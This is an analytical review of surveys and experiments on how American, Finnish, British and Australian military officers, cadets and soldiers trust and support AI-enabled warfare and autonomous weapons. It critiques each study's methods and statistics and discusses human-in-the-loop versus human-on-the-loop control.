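For his second experiment, Lushenko divided AI-enabled warfare into four types, according to whether AI helps with battlefield or strategic decisions and whether a human or a machine is in charge. Lushenko's *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023) gives them these names:

| | Human oversight | Machine oversight |
|---|---|---|
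| Battlefield decisions | Centaur | Minotaur |
| Strategic decisions | Mosaic | Singleton |

The defence analyst Paul Scharre popularised the idea of centaur teams, in which a human decides and machines carry out the decision. The name comes from the creature in Greek myth with a human head and torso on a horse's body. In a minotaur team, named after the creature with a bull's head on a human body, the AI decides and humans carry out its orders. The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke argued in 2023 that future teams of people and machines were more likely to be minotaurs than centaurs.

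Software that directed an infantry company might send one platoon to a crossroads, assign another to search a building and label the men approaching a third as hostile. Soldiers would still pull the triggers, so a human would technically be in the loop for each shot, but the software would have determined where the soldiers were, whom they faced and what they believed about those people. The usual argument about autonomous weapons, which is about whether a machine should be allowed to fire, hardly applies to this arrangement. Sparrow worries about how civilians under occupation would see it if a soldier at a checkpoint could explain his presence only by saying that a computer had sent him.

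The label covers more than one arrangement. Henschke says in the podcast that AI in such a force would be more likely to make strategic decisions than decisions to kill, whereas Lushenko defines minotaur warfare as battlefield decision-making. Lushenko also describes technology under machine oversight as "killer robots", with the human off the loop. An officer who read about a battlefield technology under machine oversight might have imagined software giving orders to soldiers, or an armed drone choosing its own targets. These raise different problems, so an officer could support one without supporting the other.

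### Supporting systems they do not trust

Lushenko randomly assigned officers at the two war colleges to five groups. Four groups each read about a different one of the four types, and a baseline group read a description that did not specify the level of decision-making or who was in charge. The officers then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from 1 to 5. If turnout was similar to that of the conjoint experiment, each group had only about 20 people.

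Officers trusted singleton warfare least, at 18.8 per cent below the baseline. Trust in mosaic warfare, in which humans oversee AI that helps with strategy, was 10.5 per cent below the baseline. Lushenko concludes that officers prefer human control of strategic AI. The lower trust in singleton warfare than in mosaic warfare supports him, but only the singleton result was statistically significant in both of his analyses.

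Support was also low for singleton warfare (18.3 per cent below the baseline), but officers supported minotaur warfare more than any other type, and significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko calls this a "trust paradox" and considers it a serious problem. He thinks officers support minotaur warfare because they expect it to shorten the time between finding a target and attacking it, which American commanders consider essential for defeating a major power. He also suspects they feel obliged to support it. In the podcast, he said senior officers had been "enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust", because their superiors present AI as decisive.

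This may be true, but the ratings do not show it. He would need to find out whether officers felt under pressure, for example by comparing anonymous answers with answers that their commanders could see. A less troubling explanation is that officers may support adopting a system they do not trust to perform well, because the alternatives are worse or because units can learn whether it works only by using it. The US Air Force put Auto-GCAS into F-16 squadrons when many pilots did not yet trust it, and this turned out to be a good decision.

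The averages also don't show that officers support systems they distrust. If average support for minotaur warfare were 3.6 and average trust were 3.2 (invented figures), most officers might trust the technology moderately and support it slightly more. Lushenko writes that officers generally distrusted these technologies, so some probably did support what they distrusted, but only a count of individual officers would show how many.

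Gaps like this may be common. Lushenko also surveyed US Army chaplains about drone strikes and found that they could regard a strike as legitimate but support it less. A researcher who asks for only one kind of opinion about a weapon may therefore get a misleading picture. The gap becomes a practical problem when senior officers buy equipment because they support it, but the units that receive it do not trust it enough to turn it on.

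Officers who thought that the United States must adopt AI because other countries were doing so tended to trust it more, while more educated officers trusted it less. The first result is compatible with the conjoint experiment, in which it made no difference whether China or France had the technology, because mentioning China in a description is unlikely to change what an officer already believes about an arms race. Such beliefs may also affect which uses of AI officers consider acceptable, the subject of the surveys of Finnish staff officers in *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*.

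### Cadets who trust more and demand less accuracy

If minotaur teams become common, the people taking orders from software will mostly be junior. Lushenko and Sparrow studied future officers in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), which questions the common assumption that junior personnel will readily trust AI. Discussing the results with colleagues in the podcast, Lushenko said that cadets could be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare about as much as they already trusted AI for strategic decisions. This implies that they trusted minotaur warfare less at the time. The claim about training is harder to assess because it requires comparing trained and untrained cadets, or the same cadets before and after training.

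The cadets had some reservations about AI. Kahn and colleagues write that the military samples in this research trust AI in theory but have a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". According to Lushenko, the cadet study and his war-college results both show that service members want AI to assist human judgment without replacing it, and that they care whether its use complies with the law.

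Lushenko made a more direct comparison in November 2023 by giving the conjoint experiment to cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. Nearly 500 cadets completed it, producing more than 4,000 ratings, according to the Modern War Institute. The comparison is unusually close for this field because both groups rated systems built from the same features, only a month apart.

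The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, which might misidentify more targets, particularly when the systems contributed the most to the mission. Lushenko says their greater trust did not come from misplaced optimism, but his results do not settle this. A cadet who accepts a less accurate system may have weighed the risk and decided the mission justified it, or may not realise how much harm a misidentified target can cause. An officer who has investigated a mistaken strike would probably understand that harm better.

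The American cadets' ratings may be consistent with the Australian survey, in which more than 86 per cent of cadets called inaccurate targeting an important risk. The Australians could call every risk important without trading one against another. The Americans had to give each system a single rating, so a cadet who disliked inaccuracy might still rate an inaccurate system highly if it helped to win the battle. The American result also compares cadets with colonels, so the cadets may have cared a good deal about precision, only less than the colonels did.

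Lushenko attributes the difference to generations and calls the cadets "digital natives", people who grew up with computers. In the podcast, he was less sure and said they might be digital immigrants as much as natives. Either way, Sparrow doubts that older officers should defer to the cadets. He argues that people who grow up with a technology may learn that the early fears about it were silly, but may also stop noticing real problems.

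The cadets were younger than the senior officers and had never commanded a unit or been responsible for a strike, so the data cannot separate the effect of generation from that of experience. Today's colonels might have given similar answers when they were 20. If so, the cadets will become more demanding as they gain experience, and armies should not plan on a generation of officers who tolerate inaccurate machines. It is also unclear whether greater trust would make cadets more likely to follow an algorithm's bad advice, which Kahn and colleagues tested separately at West Point. Lushenko or a successor would have to repeat the experiment when these cadets reach the war colleges, probably in the 2040s, to find out whether the difference is generational.

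## Finnish and British staff officers

Maija Turunen and Maria Keinonen of the Finnish National Defence University surveyed 134 students on Finland's General Staff Officer Course between 2023 and 2025, and published the results in June 2026 as *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*. Students on the course have served for about ten to fifteen years, longer than the American cadets but not as long as most of the war-college officers.

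The respondents came from every branch of the Finnish Defence Forces and from the Border Guard. Of the students invited, 69 per cent responded and about 60 did not. This is a good response rate for the field; at West Point, 45 per cent of the invited cadets completed the survey on algorithms' advice. However, Keinonen is a lieutenant colonel who teaches at the university, and the students answered on an online learning platform, so some may have written what they thought an instructor would like to read.

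Each student rated six statements, three about AI and three about cyber warfare, on a five-point scale from "fully disagree" to "fully agree". About 68 per cent also added comments. Turunen and Keinonen sorted the comments into themes and used words such as "many" and "several" to describe how common each view was. Their main conclusions are that officers accept military AI largely because adversaries use it, want humans involved in decisions, and want to understand how AI reaches its results. None of the six statements mentioned adversaries, human oversight or transparency, so these conclusions must rest on the comments.

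The questions assumed that the law allowed each use of AI and that other NATO members had approved something similar. An officer whose main worry was legality, or being the first ally to try something, therefore had to set that worry aside. Moshkina and Arkin similarly assured respondents that a robot's killing would be lawful.

### Orders from a machine

The first statement was that advanced AI "could independently manage precisely defined and limited military operations", including by giving orders to soldiers. This is close to minotaur warfare, which American war-college officers supported more than the other types in Lushenko's second experiment. Many of the Finnish officers, however, wrote that AI cannot and should not make decisions for humans, above all decisions about lives, lethal force or legal liability. They were much happier for AI to plan, model options and risks, and support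 a human's decision.

Some saw exceptions. For example, they thought AI could give an order as well as a human when there is practically no alternative to it. If sensors detect shells that will land on a company in 15 seconds, software could order everyone to take cover. No officer would decide differently, and soldiers would die if the software waited for one to decide. But whether there is an alternative often depends on whether the software has correctly identified what is happening. An order to retreat looks just as obvious when the map shows enemy units on both flanks, but it would be a serious mistake if half of those units did not exist.

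Another suggestion was that AI could give orders to autonomous systems but not to people. Soldiers would then not have to obey a machine, but if the autonomous systems were armed, there would be no human between the software's decision and the shot. An officer who insists on human responsibility for lethal force should arguably object to this more than to software that commands soldiers, because soldiers can refuse an order.

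Turunen and Keinonen add their own objection that AI cannot set soldiers an example or keep up their will to fight. This is a good reason not to let software command a company for a month, but it hardly applies to an order to take cover.

The ratings for this statement are hard to interpret because of the word "could". Officers might disagree because they think that today's AI is not good enough or that no AI should ever command soldiers, and the comments contain both reasons. Better technology would answer only the first objection. Many officers also found it difficult to say what counts as a strictly limited operation. The researchers saw no evidence in the comments that anyone had misunderstood the questions, but officers can understand a statement and still have different things in mind when they rate it.

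### In the loop or on the loop

Turunen and Keinonen summarise the officers' demand for human involvement as "Human-on-the-Loop". In many of the comments, however, officers asked for more than the power to stop a system. The researchers also connect some of these comments with "human in the loop" thinking, in which AI supports the decision and humans "always have the last word". When commenting on whether to limit AI to routine tasks, officers also wanted humans to remain "in the loop".

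If the software running an operation decided that a platoon should fire on a barn while the platoon's commander was busy on the radio, the platoon would fire with a human on the loop, because nobody had objected, but hold its fire with a human in the loop, because nobody had approved. By "the last word", the officers almost certainly meant more than a veto, since they also wrote that AI should not make decisions for humans.

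At one point the researchers use an even looser standard. They argue that a commander decides whether to use an AI-operated weapon, so the decision "will remain with a human". By that reasoning, using a weapon that chose its own targets for a week would still count as a human decision because somebody had switched it on. The officers who wanted a human to answer for lethal force probably wanted something stricter. The paper's abstract also uses the phrase "Human-on-the-Loop", so a planner who read only the abstract might build a system that acts unless someone objects, even though many officers had asked for one that waits for a human to approve.

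### Relying on a picture made by software

The third statement was that the officer could "directly rely" on a common operational picture generated by an AI system in multi-domain operations. A common operational picture is a shared display, usually a map, of where friendly and enemy forces are and what they are doing. Multi-domain operations combine forces on land, at sea and in the air with operations in space and cyberspace.

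Many officers said they could trust the picture if the system had been tested enough, had proved reliable in practice, and used logic they could understand. Some thought AI would make fewer mistakes than a single human and would be particularly good at combining large amounts of data. Many still wanted a human to interpret the result. A large group was not yet ready to trust AI with this task but did not rule out doing so in the future.

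The F-16 pilots' trust was likewise tied to performance, but much less to understanding. Turunen and Keinonen nevertheless conclude, from their own survey and the Australian and American ones, that officers trust military AI more when they understand how it works. None of these studies tested that conclusion. The Finnish officers and Australian cadets said what they would want from a system they had not used, and neither of Lushenko's experiments varied how well officers understood the technology.

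Understanding may also be hard to provide. The researchers warn that software which keeps learning can change in ways that neither its designer nor its user can trace. If so, a successful test in spring may be a poor guide to how the system will behave in autumn. An army could freeze the software between tests, but it would then wait longer for improvements, a drawback if it adopted AI to keep up with an enemy.

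A human interpreter is a weaker safeguard when AI produces a picture of the battlefield than when it recommends an action. An officer can ask why the software recommends striking a bridge, but won't see anything to question on a map that leaves out an enemy battalion. To catch the error, an analyst would have to go back to the drone images, radio intercepts and patrol reports, and doing that for the whole map would use up most of the time the AI had saved.

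### The change in autumn 2025

The second statement was that the use of AI "should be limited to routine data collection and monitoring tasks". Officers who agreed cited the current state of the technology, ethics, and the human ability to think originally. Those who disagreed called the limit harmful and a deliberate weakening of their own side. They preferred to set limits case by case, according to a system's reliability, security and usability.

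Turunen and Keinonen report that the answers changed significantly in the autumn of 2025. Most responses now favoured using AI to its full extent and as widely as possible. The officers argued that limits would only give the adversary the advantage. They believed that not every country is as rational as Western ones, and that others will put AI to wider military use whatever Finland does.

This is weak evidence that Finnish officers changed their minds. The later answers came from a different intake of students, so they do not show that any individual thought differently than before. The researchers do not give the number of respondents in each intake, and they ran no statistical test, so their word "significant" has only its everyday meaning. If the 134 officers had formed two groups of 67 (an invented split), a gap of up to about 17 percentage points between the groups could easily have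 arisen by chance. There were also six statements in which a shift might appear. Even if opinion had stayed exactly the same, the probability that at least one of six unrelated statements would pass the usual 5 per cent test is about a quarter:

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26

The comments are better evidence than the ratings. They changed in the same direction as the ratings, and a chance swing in ratings would not normally come with such a consistent explanation. But students on one course hear the same lectures and argue with one another, so a persuasive teacher or a few forceful classmates could have produced one in one intake and not in the next.

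The change also seems to have been narrow, since Turunen and Keinonen mention it only for the statement about limiting AI to routine tasks. If answers to the other two AI statements stayed roughly the same, the later officers were less willing to do without AI but no more willing to take orders from it or rely on its maps.

The war in Ukraine may explain the shift. Kirichenko (2025) reported in the US Army War College's online journal that both Russia and Ukraine were developing AI-powered targeting systems by October 2025. A UK Parliament committee report also found that both sides had used AI, and that Ukraine's uses included analysing battlefield data. However, AI had also improved a great deal since 2023, and by 2025 many of the officers had probably used a chatbot at work or at home. That alone would have made limiting AI to routine tasks seem a greater loss to them, whatever Russia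 was doing. Asking the officers how often they used AI would have helped to separate the two explanations.

### If the adversary uses it

The officers' argument about the adversary has a sound practical basis. Kirichenko writes that AI has raised the accuracy of first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, from 30–50 per cent to about 80 per cent. On those figures, a side without AI needs 1.6 to 2.7 times as many drones to score the same number of hits. Finland has fewer than six million people and a long border with Russia, so it could not easily make up that difference.

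This is a strong argument against confining AI to routine tasks, but it does not settle how much control humans should keep. A drone can home in on a target its pilot has picked, so Finland could gain much of the accuracy while keeping a human in the loop. Speed is a harder problem, and some officers mentioned the need to fight other AI. Suppose software takes 20 seconds to locate an enemy gun, an officer takes 60 to approve the strike, and the shells take another 60 to land. If the gun drives away three minutes after firing, the shells arrive in time even with the officer's check. If it leaves after two minutes, they arrive in time only without the check. In the second case, officers who want both the fullest use of AI and the final decision would have to choose between them, a choice the survey did not require.

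The remark about less rational countries weakens the argument. The argument holds only if the adversary's systems are effective, and an irrational adversary will sometimes field AI that does not work, which it would be a mistake to copy. A Russian officer can also make the same argument about NATO, and each side's programme then becomes the reason for the other's. Turunen and Keinonen acknowledge a dilemma for Western states committed to international treaties. Their respondents did not have to face it, because the questions were based on the assumption that the law was no obstacle.

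The researchers' conclusion is blunter than the comments they report. They write that "a small nation cannot afford moral superiority" and end with General Douglas MacArthur's line that in war there is no substitute for victory. None of the statements tested that view. In comments on cyber operations with uncertain consequences, officers accepted more risk if the survival of the state was at stake and wanted more caution when attacking. They also wanted some assessment of the effects on bystanders and society.

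The researchers add that American officers give the same reason for developing military AI, citing Lushenko. The American evidence is mixed. Officers who felt the United States had to keep up tended to trust AI more, but their trust did not clearly depend on which country already had a technology. Officers also trusted unregulated systems less, even when they read that China or Russia was adopting the same technology, according to Lushenko's commentary for the Modern War Institute. The American public may react differently. Lushenko cites a 2016 study by Horowitz in which international competition could raise public support for fully autonomous weapons.

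Richard Knighton, the head of Britain's armed forces, makes the argument too. He said the country would have a clear advantage if it kept pace with the most advanced AI, and added, "If we don't, we'll lose." City AM's *UK defence chief* reports that he was announcing a task force to speed up the use of AI in work ranging from intelligence and planning to autonomous systems. His warning covers all of these together, although falling behind in one may be much more dangerous than falling behind in another. He was also making a public case for a new programme, and his remarks are weak evidence of what the officers below him think.

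### A British study of a different technology

According to Lushenko, a 2025 study explored the attitudes of senior officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College, where Britain prepares officers for senior posts. He says they drew on much the same factors as the American officers he studied when judging AI for tactical, operational and strategic decisions. He suggests from this that his findings may hold in other countries.

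The study he cites, *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere* (Miron, Sattler and colleagues, 2025), is about human augmentation, which it defines as using science or technology to raise a person's performance, temporarily or permanently, above the human body's normal capabilities. A drug that keeps a pilot alert for two days would be an example. The abstract doesn't mention AI or tactical, operational and strategic decisions, so the study is poor support for a claim about the conditions British officers attach to AI at each level.

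Miron and colleagues had earlier proposed nine ethical principles for augmentation in defence:

- necessity
- human dignity
- informed consent
- transparency and accountability
- equity
- privacy
- ongoing review
- international law
- broader social impact

They then held nine focus groups and ran a web survey of 43 serving military personnel. Participants judged how important and appropriate each principle was when armed forces develop, adopt and introduce augmentation. The researchers examined participants' reasons and whether the ratings varied with experience and social background, then suggested refinements to the principles.

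Some of these principles would also apply to AI. An officer who wants accountability and respect for international law when the army gives soldiers a drug presumably wants them when it buys a drone. Informed consent is different, because soldiers can agree to or refuse augmentation of their own bodies, but nobody asks the people an autonomous weapon might kill. An officer who thinks consent is essential for a brain implant could hold any view on whether a human must approve each strike. The survey was also small, and even a random sample of 43 people would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

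Lushenko's article is inconsistent on this point. Towards the end, he writes that there is no empirical evidence on how cultural differences may shape military trust in AI, and he cites the same British study. The later statement is more accurate, at least for Britain.

The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025) gives closer evidence of what British officers might think about AI. It draws on interviews about AI in battlefield command with defence practitioners, legal experts and people leading the adoption of AI. The researchers identified problems with technological limits, legal accountability, the involvement of private companies and the way front-line AI turns more of war into data. They expect AI to make commanders more agile and give them a clearer view, but also to change how command posts work and how military people see themselves.

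The Finnish officers shared the concerns about immature technology and legal liability. Turunen and Keinonen report no comments about private companies, perhaps because none of their statements were about who would build the software or control its updates. The British interviewees included lawyers and officials as well as people with military experience, so the interviews cannot show how common these concerns are among officers. Students at Britain's staff college could rate the three statements about AI from the Finnish study in a few minutes, which would allow the first close comparison between the two countries.

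## American soldiers who tried prototypes in exercises

Surveys of cadets and staff officers leave out the enlisted infantry soldiers who would have to fight beside armed robots. The US Army's Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory has reached some of these soldiers at exercises where units try new weapons. The laboratory is part of the Armaments Center at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey, which develops weapons for the Army.

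The laboratory published two papers by Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues in 2025. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* describes how they collected measures of trust from 114 soldiers. *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* summarises a survey of more than 130 soldiers, mostly American, about what autonomous weapons should do and how people should control them.

### Six events, from a table-top battle to live fire

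The trust research was part of a Defense Department effort, begun in 2023, to measure whether people's trust in AI matches its reliability. Most of the weapons were armed drones and armed robot dogs. The soldiers' contact with them varied widely.

| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Planned two infantry attacks, first without robots and then with the armed drones and robot dogs expected by 2030 and 2040 |
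| Drone demonstration | 10 | Watched four kinds of drone in live drops, handled the equipment and heard explanations of its failures |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Fought with a simulated armed drone and robot dog |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Tried new systems in mock battles over three weeks, by day and night |
| Engineering event | 23 | Took part in platoon exercises with a robot dog and AI planning software |
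| Live fire | 24 | Trained with a drone that dropped practice rounds (18) or a robot dog that fired live ones (6) |

In the last three events, 65 soldiers had some contact with real equipment in the field. The other 49 imagined the weapons, watched them or used simulated ones, although the ten at the demonstration already had extensive experience with similar systems.

Even the 65 may not have used an autonomous weapon as defined here. Mezzacappa and colleagues refer to "potential autonomous capabilities" and do not specify how much each machine did by itself. A soldier who steers a drone over a target and presses a button to drop a round learns little about whether software should choose the target.

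Most of the 114 were infantry soldiers or infantry officers, so they already did the job in which the robots would be used. The Australian and American cadets had yet to serve as officers, and most war-college officers were well past leading a platoon. The Australian researchers had recommended surveying sergeants next. This sample probably includes some, but the published results do not separate answers by rank.

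### Comparing a robot with a battle buddy

Researchers had developed the existing trust questionnaires mostly with civilians or young military personnel with little operational experience. The laboratory wanted questions about fighting. A West Point cadet interning there introduced its researchers to a major and a sergeant first class, who advised on the new questionnaire.

It asks soldiers whether they would prefer AI or a "battle buddy" (a fellow soldier) for actions that could get people killed. These include staying hidden, avoiding fire on friendly troops, providing covering fire, guarding a flank and carrying out orders to kill without close supervision. Soldiers give ratings from 1 to 5, answer true-or-false questions and briefly explain their views in writing. Comparing AI with a person is useful because a soldier who doubts a robot's covering fire may also doubt a new private's.

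To test the questionnaire, the researchers ran a factor analysis, which finds questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together. If ten questions all measure trust, soldiers who score high on one should usually score high on the rest. The analysis produced four groups of questions:

- whether the device works and follows the mission plan
- whether it is negligent or dangerous
- how it compares with a soldier
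- a puzzling group of questions that were positive about trust but had a negative statistical link to the factor

Mezzacappa and colleagues conclude that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust". They attribute this partly to questions that were confusing or covered two things at once. To give an invented example, a soldier whose robot was accurate but very hard to control could not sensibly rate the statement "The robot is accurate and easy to control".

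The test was also small. It used answers from the virtual environment, the force-on-force exercise and the engineering event, which had 67 participants in total. With so few people, a different set of soldiers might have produced different groups.

Eleven members of one platoon answered a questionnaire before training on an armed drone, after training, after platoon missions and after company missions. Their trust scores could show whether training or use changed the soldiers' views, but the researchers have not published them.

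The live-fire event could have tested whether users' trust matched how well the drones performed, because the researchers divided the 18 drone users into three groups whose drones were meant to perform with different degrees of success. But the event ended when all three drones had broken. The robot dog also malfunctioned, and only four of its six users adjusted its sights and completed a round of practice.

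### A month of video and audio

Researchers also spent a month with soldiers and their commanders, from before the soldiers trained on the new equipment until after the mock battles. They attached audio recorders to uniforms and packs, clipped cameras to the operators and followed the platoons with other cameras. They recorded soldiers planning missions, fighting, assessing the damage and reviewing what had gone wrong.

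Recordings like these can reveal reliance that a questionnaire would miss, but the researchers were still analysing them when they published and report no findings about trust from them.

The researchers used their observations from the exercises to help build the virtual environment. They copied the terrain and scenarios from the table-top exercise and added mistakes that operators and machines had made there and in the mock battles. They could then measure how soldiers performed with the weapons and relied on them, without waiting for the same fault to recur in the field.

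### Low trust in an earlier armed robot

Another Army laboratory has published trust scores from soldiers who used armed prototypes. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2020 study of a platoon at Fort Carson, Colorado. Eight soldiers inside a crewed vehicle remotely drove the robotic vehicles or fired their weapons.

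The soldiers rated the robots from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. The operators who drove the robots gave average ratings of 1.57 for trustworthiness and 1.86 for safety, while the gunners gave 3.50 and 3.67. Yet three of the four crews scored at least 600 out of 700 in live-fire gunnery.

Even after substantial training, the crews did many tasks by hand, so they could shoot well without trusting the robots. The vehicles had technical faults, and their speed was limited when they drove themselves. The soldiers' low trust may therefore have matched what the prototypes could do, and it is weak evidence of how they would judge a finished product. By contrast, F-16 pilots' trust in their collision-avoidance system grew after it had begun saving aircraft.

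The gunners rated the robots' autonomous capability only 2.00, although they had not used the self-driving function. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators influenced the gunners' rating. If so, some opinions from people counted as having used the robot were second-hand.

### Which jobs soldiers would hand over

For their survey of what soldiers want, the Picatinny researchers used four questionnaires, given at exercises and online between December 2023 and September 2024. In one, they asked 88 soldiers to write about fully autonomous weapons, and in another they asked 140 to rate ten statements about battlefield robots. In the other two, they asked 22 and 10 respondents how confident an AI would have to be before a soldier acted on its output.

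Mezzacappa and colleagues report that soldiers were generally more comfortable letting AI detect and identify targets and carry out surveillance than letting it perform lethal tasks, though they give no percentages for individual tasks. The soldiers disagreed widely about lethal force. Some would never use an autonomous weapon. Others would accept one if a human supervised it, gave permission or pulled the trigger, and still others would let AI identify, target and attack by itself.

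The middle position includes both a human in the loop and a human on the loop, and the researchers do not say how many soldiers wanted each. They also report nothing specific about tracking targets or deciding which to attack first.

*Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations*, a set of conference slides (Mezzacappa, 2025), reports that soldiers suggested using these weapons for reconnaissance, carrying loads, evacuating casualties and clearing routes. They also suggested using them to support an attack with fire and to go ahead of the troops and make first contact with the enemy. Sending a robot first would protect the soldiers behind it, but it would also leave identifying people to the robot when the unit knows least about who is there.

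Soldiers mostly wanted a company or a larger unit to hold the weapons and lend them to platoons when needed. A more experienced commander would then decide when to use them.

The soldiers expected autonomous weapons to make units more lethal, improve survival and reduce workload, but did not regard the weapons as teammates or substitutes for people. They also thought someone would have to stay close to the machine and watch it carefully, which would use up some of the labour it saved. Staying close would also limit how much the machine could keep that soldier out of danger.

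### Stops, joysticks and simple controls

When soldiers advised the engineers, they most often asked for weapons that were simple, reliable and would not slow the unit down. They also worried about batteries, weather, lost network connections and machines that could not adapt to surprises. Their doubts about the weapons were therefore only partly about AI, since a soldier may reject a robot dog for being too heavy, regardless of what it can recognise.

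The soldiers wanted emergency stops, kill switches and a display of the system's status. One said, "Make sure the thing doesn't kill me". They also wanted to control the system's use of lethal force, but without burdensome controls. These wishes can conflict, because an operator who has to approve every shot may have to stop watching for danger to do so.

Many soldiers preferred joysticks or controllers like those of a games console and doubted that voice commands would work in the chaos of battle. *Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory serves as bridge between Soldier and system* (Barth, 2026) describes a later experiment on remotely driven vehicles in which soldiers tried eight controllers, and some performed better with one they did not prefer. Dominic Cheng, one of the researchers, concluded that asking soldiers what they like is "not sufficient" without measuring their performance.

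### How sure the machine must be

In their written answers, soldiers wanted AI to tell friend from foe with at least 90 per cent accuracy. Some wanted it to recognise friendly forces and civilians every time and never fire on its own side.

Ninety per cent accuracy may be much less safe than it sounds. Suppose, using invented figures, that a drone examines 200 people in a town, of whom 20 are enemy fighters and 180 are not. If it classifies 90 per cent of each group correctly, it labels 18 fighters as enemies, but also 18 people who are not, so half of its proposed targets would be wrong. No engineer can promise perfection, but the soldiers who demanded it had a reason to want more than 90 per cent.

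Twenty-two soldiers answered the first questionnaire on confidence. They gave the confidence that an AI would have to report about a person, a robot dog and a vehicle before they would act at different stages of the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. They required at least 60 per cent, and the average was between 70 and 80 per cent.

This seems lenient beside the 90 per cent demanded for accuracy. If the AI's confidence were well calibrated, a soldier who acted whenever it reported 75 per cent would act on a mistake a quarter of the time. But the question was about when a soldier would act, so the soldier could still check the target first. Some early actions may also have been as minor as pointing a camera.

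The published figures combine the stages and targets, so they do not show whether soldiers required more confidence to fire than to keep watching. The questionnaire with ten respondents compared strict and permissive rules for opening fire, but the paper gives no separate results for it. Mezzacappa and colleagues advise caution because so few people answered.

Soldiers also wanted to know how a system told friend from foe and how often it had succeeded or failed on similar missions. Those who would decide on its use particularly wanted to try it themselves in varied and difficult conditions. Second to that, they valued the word of soldiers who had done so.

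The researchers do not separate users' answers from non-users', so the survey cannot show whether the two groups wanted different things. They acknowledge that some questions were hard to read and did not distinguish well enough between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons. In future, they want to ask soldiers about particular functions after they have operated a weapon or at least seen it demonstrated, which should leave less room for "abstract theoretical speculations".

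### A laboratory inside the weapons developer

The laboratory's parent organisation, the Armaments Center, has a stake in the answers because it works on the same kinds of weapon that the laboratory was measuring soldiers' trust in. The Center developed a standard connection for attaching lethal payloads to drones, according to the U.S. Army's *Lethal unmanned aerial systems*. It also helped to lead an event at Fort Drum, New York, that demonstrated a robot dog armed with a rifle, according to TWZ's *Robot Dog With Gun Turret For Hunting Aerial Drones Being Tested*.

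This casts more doubt on some findings than on others. Developers need to hear that a battery dies or a controller is confusing, because soldiers will leave the weapon behind if these problems aren't fixed. They have less reason to look for evidence that they should not build the weapon at all. The 88 soldiers who wrote about autonomous weapons were giving guidance to engineers already developing them, so it was natural to suggest improvements. The finding that respondents generally encouraged development therefore deserves more caution than their complaints about reliability.

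The researchers partly offset this problem by reporting that some soldiers would never use such weapons and by publishing the poor result of their own trust questionnaire. They also want "disinterested third parties" to test the weapons and commanders to see the results. But they do not describe any outside check on their surveys, and the Armaments Center's own programme approved the survey procedures. In the trust paper, they count the support of the engineers who build the systems as a strength. Their support probably made the tests more realistic, but it also meant the engineers helped create the conditions under which soldiers judged their work.

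Mezzacappa and colleagues invite readers to draw their own conclusions from the soldiers' written answers, which they say are in appendices, but the published paper has no appendices. Releasing the answers without names would let outsiders count how many soldiers refused autonomous weapons outright and how many wanted to pull the trigger themselves.

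## What cadets do with an algorithm's advice

Kahn and colleagues recorded how 236 West Point cadets responded to advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, rather than only asking for their opinions. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians who had done the same task three years earlier. Cadets followed an algorithm's wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians did. The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice equally often, but that result probably comes from how they counted the trials.

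The civilians came from a larger 2022 survey, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). It tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. To match the cadets, Kahn and colleagues kept only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

### Friendly or enemy

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's. They learned to check three features: how the wings taper, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five aircraft, with no time limit, and learned after each one whether they were right. In the ten real rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. They could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer in the first five, but one of the three features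 was completely hidden in the last five.

Suppose a cadet looks at an aircraft's wings and tail and answers "friendly". On the next screen, she reads that an AI algorithm has identified the aircraft as an enemy, and that the algorithm "has undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions". The screen also repeats her first answer, which she can keep or change.

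The experiment had nine conditions. Eight of them combined three factors: whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human analyst, whether participants read that it was extensively tested and trained or "still undergoing testing and being trained", and whether its advice was right or wrong. In the ninth, participants read that their team could not reach them, and they moved on with no chance to change their answer. The experiment could therefore detect errors of commission but not errors of omission.

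A computer chose at random whether the advice was right, so every kind of adviser was right about half the time, no better than guessing between the two possible answers. The participants did not know this, but in the easier rounds they could do well by checking the aircraft themselves.

### What the percentages count

The main results come from the easier rounds in which an algorithm gave the advice.

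| Result | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| "Rejected" right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following wrong advice when given it | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The first two percentages for following wrong advice, 3.9 and 9.0, are shares of all trials, including those where the advice was right and this mistake was impossible. The estimates in the last row are about twice as large because they come from a statistical model that used only the trials with wrong advice, 870 across both groups. If half of the cadets' 516 trials had wrong advice, their 20 errors would be 7.8 per cent of those 258 trials, close to the model's 8.3.

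The larger figures are more useful for judging what happens when software makes a mistake. Cadets followed wrong advice about one time in 12, and civilians more than one time in six. The model's margins of error do not overlap (4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets, 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians).

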